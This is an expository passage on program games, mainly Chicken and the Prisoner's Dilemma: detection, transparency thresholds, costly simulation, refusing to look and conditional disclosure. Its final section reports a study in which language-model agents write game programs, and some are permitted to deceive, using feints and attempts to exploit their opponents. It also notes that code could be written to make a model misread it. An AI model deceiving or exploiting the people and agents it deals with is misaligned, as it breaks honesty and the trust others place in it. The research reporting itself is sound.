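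Mutual swerving can also survive some uncertainty about the other program. Suppose both programs normally swerve, but each has probability d of detecting an opponent that will go straight, in which case it goes straight too. A designer who switches to going straight averages 3(1 − d), which is no more than the 2 from mutual swerving if d is at least 1/3. If we swap the 1s and 0s to get a Prisoner's Dilemma, d has to be at least 1/2. Detection can be less reliable in Chicken because the punishment is harsher, with a designer who is caught getting 0 instead of 1.

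False alarms are harder to control in Chicken. A program that mistakes a swerving opponent for one that goes straight will go straight itself, and gets 3 instead of 2. Each designer therefore wants their own program to be oversensitive, but if both programs raise a false alarm in the same game, they crash.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial transparency with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They varied the lists to remove from 0% to 100% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity. Programs that were hard to distinguish had similar behavior in one series of experiments and similar code in the other.

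Each program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it was meant to cooperate with exceeded a set level, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. This makes even DupocBot exploitable, because it may cooperate with an opponent that is probably a cooperator but turns out not to be.

Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When the lists were based on behaviour and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, the threshold was 14% for lists based on behaviour and 7% for lists based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at 100% transparency.

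These thresholds depend on the assumption that programs have no short proofs that a search fails. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also do not settle whether more transparency always preserves the equilibria that less transparency allows.

The results don't carry over directly to Chicken. Below the threshold, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually fell back on mutual defection, the game's only ordinary equilibrium. Chicken has two lopsided equilibria, and the players would disagree about which to choose.

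### Paying to look

Simulating another program takes computing power, so a player may have to decide whether it is worth doing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this kind of choice in games where one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other.

Even a small cost to observe the leader can undermine commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower in many standard games has to pay a little to see the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. In the market with two firms, a follower who is sure that the leader will expand has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can hold without the follower noticing. Commitment regains its value in models where players are not perfectly rational.

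Suppose that in Chicken, player 2 can pay c to learn player 1's move before choosing its own, and player 1 can't see whether player 2 has paid. If player 1 goes straight with probability b, learning its move is worth the smaller of b and 1 − b to player 2. So player 2 pays only if player 1 is hard to predict. When c is above 0 and below 1/2, the game has three equilibria.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average payoffs |
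|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | Swerves without looking | 3, 1 |
| Swerves | Goes straight without looking | 1, 3 |
| Goes straight with probability c | Looks a third of the time, otherwise goes straight | 1, 3 − 3c |

Player 1 gets 3 in only one of the equilibria. This stays true as the simulation penalty c falls, and the equilibrium in which player 2 sometimes simulates approaches the one that is better for player 2.

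If looking is free, player 1 can expect player 2 to look, and so goes straight. A price on looking therefore helps player 2 if it would rather not know, because it can plausibly say that it didn't look, since looking would have wasted money.

### Refusing to look

When a player loses nothing by looking at the other's move, it has to find another way to make its ignorance believable. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested whether people would do this. Two players, A and B, each demanded part of 100 points. A demanded first, and B chose beforehand whether to see A's demand. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing.

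If A knows that B will look at A's demand, A can demand 99, and B's best reply is to settle for 1. If A sees that B has chosen not to look, A can't rely on B settling for 1, and Poulsen and Roos expected an even split. But if A can't see what B chose, refusing to look gains B nothing, so B should look.

When A could see whether B chose to look, fewer than 40% of the B players refused to at first, but more than 85% did by the end of 15 rounds. When A couldn't see B's choice, only 18% refused on average. The players learned that ignorance helps only when the other side knows about it, but many needed several rounds to see that it could help.

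In Chicken, if player 2 visibly refuses to look, the players are back in the ordinary game. Player 2 then gets 1.5 on average if both players randomise, compared with 1 from looking and yielding. The gain is modest because ordinary Chicken has no equivalent of the even split for players to settle on.

### Choosing what to show

The other player can decide what to reveal. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make both their commitments and their disclosures depend on what the other side commits to and discloses. Current systems can't do this, but DiGiovanni and Clifton want to know the most cooperation it could allow.

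An example in Chicken shows why a player might attach conditions to a disclosure. Suppose player 2 may have an armoured car, so that a crash pays it 1.5 instead of 0. With armour, player 2 always goes straight, because even a crash is better than yielding. Player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 has armour and proposes a coin toss over who yields. An unarmoured player 2 accepts, and both average 2. An armoured player 2 goes straight whatever the coin shows, so they crash half the time, and player 1 averages 0.5 while player 2 averages 2.25. If player 2 could prove that it has armour, player 1 would swerve, and both would do better, with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2.

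If player 1 learns that player 2 is unarmoured and can be made to yield, player 1 may go straight and leave player 2 with a payoff of 1. Staying silent doesn't protect player 2 if armoured players always reveal their armour, because player 1 can then infer that a silent player has none.

Player 2 can solve this by disclosing whether it has armour only to a program that has already committed to yield to armoured opponents and toss a coin with the rest. If player 2 follows this rule with or without armour, its silence toward any other program doesn't reveal which is the case. Player 1 can still submit NerveBot, which ignores the disclosure, but can no longer use honest disclosure against player 2.

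The condition can also protect the player who receives the information. A player who fears learning too much can fix its program's response before the program learns anything. The program can then respond to armour without also yielding to everyone who turns out to be committed.

### Programs written by language models

In most work on program games, people write the programs and work out the results by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether language models can read and write such programs.

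They first tested how well models could read programs. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also used versions with the comments removed and the names replaced by random strings, so that models could not rely on either.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time on the original programs and 84% on the scrambled ones. Weaker models improved a lot when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, rose from 40% to 80% on the original programs. Models made more mistakes with programs that randomise.

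An error rate of 12% to 16% is far above the 1% noise in the market example. The errors also may not be random, since an opponent could write code that a model is likely to misread. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two agents, both running the Kimi K2 model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the game. Before writing, an agent could read its opponent's code from the previous stage, so it was preparing for a program that the opponent might already have replaced. The new programs could still read each other when they played.

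Each agent had one of three goals: maximise its own payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or do so with deception where it helped. The agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied mainly on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponent's program directly.

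The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and neither resembles Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Holding back doesn't prevent that loss, whereas a driver who swerves in Chicken avoids the crash.
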